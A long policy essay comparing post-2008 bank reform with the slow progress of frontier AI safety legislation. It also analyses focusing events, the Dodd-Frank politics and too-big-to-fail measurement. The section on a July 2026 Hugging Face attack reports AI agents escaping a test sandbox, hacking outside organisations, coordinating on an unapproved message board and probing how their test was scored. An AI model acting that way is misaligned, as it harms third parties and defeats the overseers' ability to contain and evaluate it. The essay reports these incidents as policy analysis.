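Kingdon listed crises and disasters among the things that push a problem into view, a category that Birkland (2018) considers too broad. Thomas Birkland's narrower term is the *focusing event*. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, lists what makes an event focusing:

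- It is sudden and rare.
- People can reasonably see it as harmful, or as a sign of harm to come.
- The harm is concentrated in one area or one community.
- The public and policymakers learn of it at the same time.

The last condition matters because the officials and lobbyists who usually manage an issue lose their head start.

Not all focusing events change the law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 led to less change, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

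Lehman's bankruptcy fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and almost everyone learned of it on the same Monday. But the harm spread across the whole economy, and trouble in mortgage markets had been building for over a year, so the early part of the crisis fits the definition poorly.

### What people had proposed before 2008

*Designation* loosely resembled a plan that the Treasury began in 2007 and its secretary, Henry Paulson, published in March 2008. The plan would eventually have made the Federal Reserve responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, including firms outside banking, but it had no list of named firms. Agencies that stood to lose authority disliked it, and Congress had no pressing reason to take it up until AIG nearly collapsed six months later.

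The idea of a *surcharge* existed mainly in research. Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2003 that supervisors should set tighter standards for institutions whose failure would do more damage. Regulators already had the power to do this, but the Basel rules of 2004 instead let the largest banks use their own risk models, a change many expected to lower their capital requirements. In September 2009, G20 leaders called for standards in proportion to the cost of a firm's failure.

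Parts of the *living will* were further along. Since 2006 New Zealand, whose largest banks belong to Australian groups, had required those banks to be able to keep running if their parent or an outside supplier failed. In 2005 the FDIC began work on a rule that would require large American banks to be able to report quickly, after a failure, which deposits it insured. Banks complained about the cost, and the FDIC didn't finish the rule until mid-2008. The rule was still far from a plan for winding down a whole banking group.

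*Stress tests* were the least novel of the four. Since the 1990s the Basel Committee had expected banks with their own trading models to run such tests, and the International Monetary Fund had tested whole countries' banking systems. Congress had ordered one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 1992. The 2009 test of American banks needed no new law, but supervisors would have struggled to justify publishing each bank's results while investors still trusted the banks.

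The best before-and-after comparison concerns a fifth measure, the legal power to wind down a large financial company. Paulson and Bernanke raised it with Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, in March 2008, just after the rescue of Bear Stearns. It "went nowhere", according to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven major American financial laws. Two years later Congress created that power in the Dodd-Frank Act. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the crisis, because the Democrats had won the presidency and many more seats in Congress in between. The crash helped them win, but it probably wasn't the only reason they did.

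### From Lehman to Dodd-Frank

Before Barack Obama took office, his advisers were already under pressure to change the rules. *After Dodd-Frank* describes the reform as partly a way to manage public anger over the bank bailouts. The Treasury published its plan in June 2009. Under the plan, the Federal Reserve would oversee the most important firms, which would face stricter standards and each have to write a plan for its own failure.

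Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, wanted a council of regulators instead, with its own head and the power to step in when an agency was too lax. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that this would be like "convening a committee to put out a fire". Bair lobbied for her council anyway, and other agencies helped, partly because they didn't want the Fed to take over their work. She also campaigned to extend the FDIC's method of closing small banks to the largest ones.

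Congress created both the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and the power to wind down large firms. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* says Bair's view emerged "essentially intact". That slightly overstates her success, since Geithner, as Treasury secretary, became the council's chair.

By then the pressure on the banks was easing. Obama had put health care first, which gave the industry time to organise. In December 2009 the House passed its bank reform bill by 223 to 202, with no Republicans in favour.

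Paul Volcker, who had run the Federal Reserve when Continental Illinois failed, had been arguing that banks with insured deposits should also be barred from trading for their own profit. The Treasury left his idea out of its plan. On 19 January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their 60th vote. Two days later Obama endorsed the ban and called it the Volcker rule. White House officials said they had settled on it before the election, but the defeat gave them another reason to look tough on banks.

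The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate. American Banker's *Senate Rejects Credit Card Amendment* reports that the Democrats got 57 on 19 May, and that two members of their own caucus voted against them. Those two, Maria Cantwell and Russ Feingold, wanted a tougher bill. The next day the leaders found the votes to end debate, and the Senate passed its version by 59 to 39, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank*.

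The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, and the Senate had to vote again in July. The count was as follows:

| | Votes |
|---|---|
| Democrats and allied independents, after the death of Robert Byrd in June | 58 |
| Feingold, still opposed | −1 |
| Republicans Scott Brown, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe | +3 |
| **Total** | **60** |

Any one of the 60 supporting senators could have stopped the bill. To keep Scott Brown's vote, negotiators dropped a $19 billion levy on large financial firms and loosened the Volcker rule so that banks could still put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. The Senate passed the final text by 60 to 39 on 15 July, and Obama signed it six days later.

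### The size cap that the Senate rejected

On 6 May 2010, two weeks before it passed its first version of the bank reform bill, the Senate voted on an amendment by two Democrats, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware. It would have forced the biggest banks to shrink.

According to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, the rejected measure would have barred any bank from holding more than 10 percent of the country's insured deposits and capped its other debts at 2 percent of GDP, or 3 percent for a financial firm that didn't own a bank. With GDP at about $15 trillion, the debt caps came to roughly $300 billion and $450 billion. According to Calhoun's *Wall Street Reform* (2010), Sherrod Brown said the six largest banks had assets worth more than 63 percent of GDP.

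The amendment's main attraction was that its fixed size limit, 2 percent of GDP, required little courage from regulators. The rest of the bill relied on officials to spot dangerous firms and act against them, which they had often failed to do.

The cap might not have made failures harmless, however. Lehman owed about $613 billion when it went bankrupt, so the limit for non-banks would have cut its debts by roughly a quarter. A Lehman three-quarters the size would very likely still have caused a panic if it had collapsed that September. Smaller firms that make the same bets can also fail together.

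The Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 33. HuffPost (2010) reported that three Republicans and Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, voted for it. Christopher Dodd, the main author of the Senate bill, voted against it. The banks had strongly opposed the cap, according to HeraldNet, and so had the Obama administration. Republicans alone couldn't have defeated it. The Nation's *Financial Oligarchy Prevails As 27 Senate Dems Join GOP* counts 27 Democrats voting against the amendment, which would have had 60 votes if they had switched.

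The Nation saw the result as proof of the banks' political power. The vote fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that size was the wrong target. Either way, 20 months after Lehman collapsed, with the public still furious, a majority of the Senate preferred to make large banks safer rather than smaller. The final act contains a much weaker limit, which stops a financial firm from buying another if the combined company would have more than 10 percent of the industry's liabilities. A firm can still grow past 10 percent without acquisitions. Kaufman voted for the act even though he thought it was inadequate.

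### Reforms in other times and places

Five earlier reforms show what governments and regulators have done with and without a crisis.

| Reform | What came before it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| US bank law of 1991 | A crisis | Congress |
| Basel I, 1988 | Neither a crisis nor a failure just before it, but a foreign debt crisis six years earlier | Central banks and supervisors |
| Spain's provisioning rule, 2000 | Neither | The central bank |
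| Canada's leverage limit, early 1980s | Neither | The bank regulator |
| Australia's insurance reforms, 2001–03 | One large failure | Parliament and the regulator |

The American law of 1991 followed well over 2,000 failures of banks and savings and loans, which specialise in mortgages. In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital fell to fixed levels. The law adopted a version of this as a remedy for forbearance. A weak bank must limit its growth, and regulators generally have 90 days to close one whose capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. The failures had dragged on for years, so they weren't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but Congress had to pass something quickly because the fund that insured bank deposits had run out of money.

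Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a minimum of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. Competition between countries provided much of the pressure for reform that public anger provided in 2010. Starting in 1982, Latin American governments stopped paying their debts, which showed how little capital many large banks had. American banks also complained that Japanese rivals with less capital could undercut them. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, and other countries had reason to join before the two imposed it on foreign banks.

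Spain's central bank introduced its rule during a lending boom because it worried that banks were setting aside too little, and it could act without a new law. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and loses an average of 1 a year. In a good year it loses only 0.2, and the rule makes it put the other 0.8 into a reserve. After five good years the reserve is 4. If the bank then loses 3 in a recession, it takes 2 from the reserve, and its profits fall only by the usual 1. The rule is evidence that regulators can act early, but not that they will do enough, because the reserves proved far too small for the property crash after 2008.

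Canada's regulator limited a bank's total assets to a multiple of its capital because the large banks had been borrowing more and more. It later set the usual limit at 20, so a bank with $5 of capital could own no more than $100 of assets, however safe they looked. A limit was already in force when two small Canadian banks failed in 1985.

The Australian insurer HIH collapsed in March 2001, owing up to A$5.3 billion more than its assets were worth. The regulator had already spent more than a year preparing stricter capital rules for insurers, so one company's failure was enough for Parliament to pass the legislation for them that September. After a public inquiry, the government also reorganised the regulator.

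The cases suggest that regulators can tighten rules in quiet times if they already have the power. New laws came after failures in both the American and Australian cases. But all five cases are reforms that happened, so they can't show how many similar proposals failed because there was no crisis.

Yale law professor Roberta Romano used a larger sample in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), covering 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. By her dates, those periods cover 21 of the 84 years. Congress therefore passed an important banking law about once every two years in those periods and about once every four years otherwise.

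Most of the laws came without a crisis, but those laws were milder. Crisis laws contained an average of 1,220 restrictive words such as "must" and "prohibited", against 339 in the others, though the crisis average covers only ten laws, and one as long as Dodd-Frank can pull it up. Romano also found that banking regulations grew almost as fast between 1961 and 1976 as after 2008, although Congress passed only one important banking law in the earlier period.

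*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranked laws by how other laws and documents cite them, much as a search engine ranks pages. It found that the idea that Congress acts only after crises fits laws on shares and bonds well, but banking laws much less. The paper advises reformers not to wait for a crisis. Romano disputes its list of laws, but her own figures also show that Congress can pass banking laws in calm years. It is less certain whether Congress can pass strict banking laws in those years.

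### Coffee against Romano

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, explains in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) why strict rules are hard to pass in calm years. Suppose a rule would cost six banks $1 billion each and save 100 million households $100 each. The country would gain $4 billion. But each bank would readily spend $20 million to defeat the rule, while few people would spend an evening fighting for $100. Coffee argues that a crash changes this, because politicians can then win support by organising angry voters. Once the anger fades, the banks regain their advantage and the rules weaken. He calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

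He thinks especially few people defend efforts to prevent a financial collapse, because those efforts can reduce lending. Even groups that usually represent investors may side with the banks.

The oldest example in Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) is weak. Coffee says Parliament restricted new companies in reaction to the South Sea crash of 1720, but Parliament passed that law in June, before the crash, and the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors, as Coffee himself notes. His American cases from the 1930s onwards are much stronger.

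Romano agrees that crises produce laws but thinks this makes the laws worse. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress acts before anyone knows what went wrong, adopts ready-made solutions that may not fit, and then can't easily correct them because American laws are hard to repeal.

The timing of Dodd-Frank supports Romano, since Congress passed the act six months before its own Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported. Congress could have made up for its ignorance by leaving more decisions to regulators, who would know more later, but Romano found no statistically significant difference between crisis laws and others in how much they delegated. Still, 22 months passed between Lehman's bankruptcy and the signing of Dodd-Frank, so "haste" better describes the bailout fund of October 2008.

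The two disagree most sharply about what happens after a crisis law passes. Coffee accepts that such laws have flaws but thinks the industry soon gets those fixed and then goes on to weaken the rules. Romano says the rules mostly pile up. She notes that the number of restrictive words in banking regulations has risen for a century with only short dips, which doesn't fit Coffee's sine curve. But word counts are a poor measure of how strict rules are. In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision, which freed many banks from rules whose wording hardly changed.

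Their disagreement matters for Romano's remedy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), she wants more crisis laws to expire after a set time unless Congress renews them, so that it can reconsider them with better information. If Dodd-Frank had been set to expire after five years, it would have needed renewal by July 2015, when Republicans controlled both chambers and few of them had voted for the act. Obama could have vetoed a repeal, but he couldn't have forced Congress to renew the law. If Coffee is right about who wins once the public stops paying attention, an expiry date would give the banks the repeal they would otherwise have to fight for. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would keep much of the benefit with less risk.

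### Whether a crisis was necessary, and whether it was enough

Without the crisis, the United States probably would not have adopted the whole package by 2011. No American authority was close to adopting any of the four tools in full in 2007, and Congress did not grant the power to wind down large firms even after Bear Stearns collapsed. The case that reform needed a crisis is strongest where Congress had to create a new power, such as the power to designate firms outside banking. It is weaker for stress tests and surcharges, because regulators already had the authority and mainly lacked the will to use it. A determined Federal Reserve could have done in 2005 roughly what Spain's central bank did in 2000.

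The crisis wasn't enough by itself. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* argues that Congress also needed a skilled advocate like Bair, because Paulson and Bernanke failed to persuade it in March 2008. That may be so, but Paulson and Bernanke were prominent, and they asked in an election year, before the worst had happened. Their failure may only show that the collapse of Bear Stearns wasn't frightening enough. The defeat of the size cap is better evidence that a crisis can fall short, because by then Congress had seen the worst and the proposal had determined sponsors.

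Having a proposal ready made a clear difference in several cases. Benston and Kaufman's plan was three years old when Congress used it, and Australia's insurance rules were well advanced when HIH failed. But critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complain that people also used Dodd-Frank to pass provisions they had drafted before the crisis. The Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit, illustrates the concern. Such trading was at most one of several causes of the crash, and the ban became law partly because Paul Volcker, who was widely respected, had it ready when the White House needed something to announce. A proposal prepared in advance is more useful if the people drafting it have also worked out which kind of failure it would prevent.

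Even a well-prepared proposal is rarely enacted unchanged. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a commission to protect borrowers from dangerous loans, and the House voted for a five-member version. Bob Corker, a Republican senator, and some of his colleagues suggested a single-director bureau inside the Federal Reserve. The Democrats accepted that design to win Republican votes, but Corker voted against the act.

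## Whether AI rules are waiting for a crisis

Governments have already passed binding rules for frontier AI developers without a large accident to prompt them, but these rules are much weaker than the ones for banks.

### Laws passed without an accident

| | Main duties | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model |
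| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents | The state can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU's AI law is the closest to the bank regime, because a regulator can order a company to change what it does. But it doesn't set a pass mark for tests or make a developer plan for its own failure. The European Parliament added the law's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. ChatGPT's popularity helped prompt those rules, much as the 2008 financial crisis prompted bank reform.

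California's law is mainly about disclosure. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its promises but can't reject a framework for being too weak. The maximum fine for a violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue.

California and New York both considered stricter AI laws than the ones they adopted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature voted for maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, which the state cut to a tenth at the governor's request. This fits Romano's finding that Congress passed milder banking laws in calm years than in crises.

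The state laws also face opposition from President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they considered "onerous" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

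OpenAI and the evaluator METR published fuller reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the attack "a quintessential warning shot", according to Common Dreams. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue". She pointed out that OpenAI had given them a hacking task and the tools for it, and that few people understand how limited such isolated environments are. Her account helps explain the attack, but it is still just as worrying for Hugging Face, and a law could require better isolation whichever description is right.

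Anthropic then reported at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it added a fourth case in September. OpenAI's agents had also probed American and Australian government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### From July to early December

Two bills reached the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, is by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

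The FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models disclose details about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside organisations review their work (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new Commerce Department official would license the reviewers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill is stronger than the Kill Switch Act in that officials wouldn't have to wait for an incident and could act against a model that a company was still testing, as OpenAI was in July.

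The FRONTIER Act was ready so quickly because Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft on 4 June, before the attack. Saxena reports that they split the draft into 11 bills to suit House committees, with the safety rules in a separate bill. The bill's most disputed part would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules for only the few laboratories with the most capable models. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and measures of how much AI was speeding up its own development. He also called for companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into during a test, and for governments to agree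 on when development should slow or stop.

The essay is less of a change than it sounds. Most of its demands were already in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June. The essay refers Congress to that plan, under which a government centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes, not block a model. A bank supervisor with those powers could criticise a living will but couldn't reject it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, which would spare OpenAI from having to follow several sets of rules.

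OpenAI changed its position on some state laws. The essay endorsed four California bills, including some the company had earlier declined to support. Newsom signed two of them the same day, setting up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the summer's incidents didn't prompt the bills but may have helped them pass.

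After Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was still negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed any weak national standard that would override state laws.

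Some senators tried to pass AI safety bills without debate, which the Senate allows if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to use this procedure for a bill on a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. By the end of the month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In the House, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess and vote on AI safeguards.

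On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into other systems
- a team to check that those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

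Large banks have similar committees and auditors, but they also have a supervisor that can punish the bank when those committees and auditors fail. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the team and auditor in place by the end of the year. The White House said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those dates make the promises easier to check. The accord may also have eased pressure on Congress, since opponents of new laws could cite it.

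The election on 3 November gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted safety rules. On the same day voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

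By early December Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress responded to voters' complaints about electricity bills by passing legislation on energy permits, which the House approved by 249 to 176 on 1 December. It requires data centres that use at least 20 megawatts to cover the extra energy and infrastructure costs they cause, according to World Journal's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署*.

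### Why the attack changed so little

The Hugging Face attack was sudden and looked like a sign of worse to come, as a focusing event should. But it had no visible victims outside the technology industry. It is hard to organise voters around the attack because nobody lost a job or a home, and even Hugging Face wasn't angry. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

The cause was fairly clear, since OpenAI had admitted that its models did it, but it was less clear what had to change. If the problem was a badly isolated test, OpenAI could fix it without a law. But the later disclosures suggest that AI agents will keep finding ways around their limits, in which case fixing one test isn't enough.

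Legislators didn't agree on a remedy either. Kennedy wanted companies to control the off switch, while the Kill Switch Act would also give officials power to order a shutdown. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new agency. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, but even the bill built around those ideas stalled over whether it should override state laws.

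AI rules had organised advocates, including more than a hundred members of Congress and two of the leading developers. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. But the president and the Speaker opposed new rules, whereas in 2009 the Treasury itself wrote the first version of the bank reforms.

The companies also largely controlled when the public learned of an incident. Some of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April. A bank run happens in public, but an AI company can often wait to announce a failed test until it has fixed the problem, when the news is less alarming.

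The scandal at Nvidia shows how fast Washington can act when conditions are better. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company was already suspected of helping to get restricted chips into China. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed that the annual defence bill would include three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland). Congress hadn't yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year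 for half a century.

No one was injured in this scandal either. But the Commerce Department already had the legal power to act, the three bills had been in preparation for months, and both parties were worried about China. Nvidia, whose lobbyists had kept a similar measure out of the defence bill a year earlier, had also lost much of its influence. Worry about China works against AI safety rules, however, because opponents argue that the rules would help China catch up.

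### The first five months of twenty-two

The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. By early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, so it is too early to conclude that the attack won't lead to a law.

| Time since the event | After Lehman | The same point after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | No reform bill had passed either chamber | December 2026: no safety law |
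| 9 months | The Treasury published its plan | April 2027 |
| 15 months | The House passed its bill | October 2027 |
| 22 months | Obama signed the act | May 2028 |

AI bills were further along in December 2026 than bank reform was in February 2009. But any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 has to start again in the new Congress, and the politics will be harder than they were for Obama. Democrats will have 56 senators, so they will need four Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override the veto.

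### Near misses, disasters and harm that can't be undone

The summer's incidents led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models and shelve a release, and led Anthropic to let in outside evaluators. These measures were voluntary, but some people hope that near misses will be enough to get AI safety laws passed. Even voluntary restraint can be legally risky. In September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would violate competition law.

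Near misses can also make people less careful. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people were more willing to take a risk after learning that earlier decisions to take it had turned out fine, partly by luck. A legislator who hears that AI agents broke into a company and nothing terrible happened could draw the same wrong lesson.

The more pessimistic view is that Congress will act only after serious harm. Liccardo complained that it was waiting for documented harm from AI, as it had with social media. The record from July to December fits this view so far. But Washington does not always wait for people to get hurt before acting on AI, as the Nvidia scandal shows, and the energy law also passed without a disaster. Strict safety rules may need more of a push, because the companies that would have to obey them are rich and the president opposes such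 rules.

Others argue that waiting is unacceptable, whatever Congress is likely to do. The crash of 2008 was terrible, but governments could put new capital into the banks, and most people eventually found work again. Nobody can take back a stolen AI model or a virus designed with its help. If the first serious AI accident had one chance in ten of causing permanent harm, a legislature that waited for it would get a better-informed law nine times out of ten, but otherwise the law would come too late. Nobody knows the real odds, but even a small chance of permanent harm is a strong reason not to wait.

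However, this argument can justify almost any rule, including a ban on technology that turns out to be harmless. Early rules can also be vague. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training system. Lorica thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but he would still support requiring laboratories to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and report serious incidents. The case for acting early is strongest for rules like these, because they impose little burden if the danger is small and would give Congress better information about whether it needs to do more.

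### If the crisis is financial

The next AI crisis could be a crash in AI shares and debt rather than an accident, and Congress would probably respond to a crash with financial rules. After the dot-com crash and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened rules for auditors and company accounts but did not address the safety of internet companies' products. The laws of late 2026 followed the same pattern. A chip scandal led to chip controls, and anger about electricity led to rules on electricity.

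The organisation of Congress would have a similar effect. The committees that oversee banks and financial markets would mainly handle the response to a crash, while the FRONTIER Act falls under the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The no-bailout resolution that House Democrats introduced in October deals only with money.

Financial trouble at AI developers could make AI less safe. Trump has already claimed that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies, and that argument would be more persuasive if some of them were close to bankruptcy. A developer short of cash might also cut its safety staff.

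On the other hand, a crash would weaken the industry's lobbyists, and legislators could attach a safety bill to a financial bill, as they attached chip controls to the defence bill. The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a draft ready, as Volcker had his trading ban ready in 2010. But they would first have to settle their dispute over state laws.

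## Checking whether the regime worked and whether it lasts

Governments wanted the post-2008 rules to convince lenders that they would lose money if a large bank failed. It is hard to check whether lenders believe this, because authorities have put few banks through the new procedures, as the Financial Stability Board (2021) acknowledged in its evaluation. Economists look for evidence in market prices and credit ratings instead.

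### Measuring the expectation of a rescue

The simplest method is to compare what a large bank pays to borrow with what a smaller bank of similar strength pays. A gap may reflect an implicit guarantee, but lenders may also accept less interest from a large bank because its bonds are easier to resell. Changes in the gap are therefore more informative than its size.

Rating agencies often give a bank one grade for its own strength and another that includes the help they expect from its government. If a bank rates BBB alone and A with help, the expected help raises its rating by three steps. By 2020, agencies had stopped assuming government support in a number of countries, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020). They still considered rescues possible, and more likely in the Middle East, Latin America and most of Asia. They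 also rated parent companies below the banks they own, which fits the plan to let the parent fail while the bank stays open.

A *credit default swap* is insurance against a borrower's default. When the borrower is a bank, this insurance is cheaper if sellers expect a government rescue, because a rescue prevents the default. It is also cheaper if the bank itself is safer, so researchers need a separate estimate of the bank's risk. They can get one from the bank's share price, because shareholders usually lose most of their money even if the government saves the bank's lenders.

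### The Financial Stability Board's evaluation

The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) compared credit default swap spreads for systemically important banks and other banks, adjusting for risk. The systemically important banks' advantage was 27 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) smaller from 2012, when the reforms began to take effect, than in 2009–11. On $1 trillion of debt, 30 basis points is $3 billion a year.

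The Board also estimated the subsidy from share prices. It built a portfolio that gains when the largest financial firms do worse than slightly smaller ones. The portfolio's average return is the extra return investors require for owning firms that a government is less likely to save. From 2012 to February 2020, it was 2.58 percent a year. The published results imply that systemically important banks' exposure to this risk was about 0.56 lower than that of other large banks. The subsidy therefore lowered the yearly return their shareholders required by 0.56 × 2.58, or 1.44 percentage points, compared with an estimated 3.87 points in 2009–11.

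The share-price figures are less reliable than they look. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) reported that an earlier version of the same method put the fall at 2.37 to 1.37 points. The Board's two methods are also in tension, because the default-swap study assumes that shareholders gain little from an expected rescue, while the share-price study can detect a subsidy only if they gain something. Both can be right if shareholders gain a little and lenders gain much more, but in that case the default swaps are the better evidence.

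The choice of starting date matters even more, because governments had just rescued many banks in 2009–11 and almost any later year would look better. The Board's 2020 report found that the funding advantage was still at least as high as before the crisis. It warned that pre-crisis prices were also a poor benchmark, because investors had underestimated the risks.

The pandemic was a partial test. Between March and August 2020, the share-price estimate of the subsidy rose by roughly half a point or more, while the default-swap study found no significant change. Governments were supporting the whole economy at the time, so neither result shows what investors expected to happen to a bank that got into trouble alone.

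The Board concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and benefited society overall. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a response to the Board's 2020 draft, objects that the Board took too narrow a view of capital. A bank with plenty of capital can absorb a loss without rushing to sell assets or cutting its lending, which helps other banks and borrowers even if people expect rescues as much as before.

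### How far the expected chance of rescue fell

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates the chance of a rescue by fitting a mathematical model of six of the largest American banks to their accounts and to the prices of their shares, options and debt. Share and option prices indicate how close a bank is to insolvency, and debt prices indicate how much lenders expect to lose. If lenders charge little interest to a bank that is fairly close to insolvency, they probably expect a rescue.

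Before the crisis, prices implied about a 95 percent chance that the government would rescue an insolvent bank, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That chance fell to around 90 percent afterwards and later to as low as 80, averaging about 87 percent after the crisis. Yet the banks' wholesale debt cost them roughly 170 percent more than before, after allowing for the risk of insolvency.

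Those two results are easier to reconcile with the example used earlier, in which a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year and its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue:

| | Before 2008 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no rescue if the bank fails | 5% | 13% |
| Interest that covers the lenders' expected loss | 0.025% | 0.065% |
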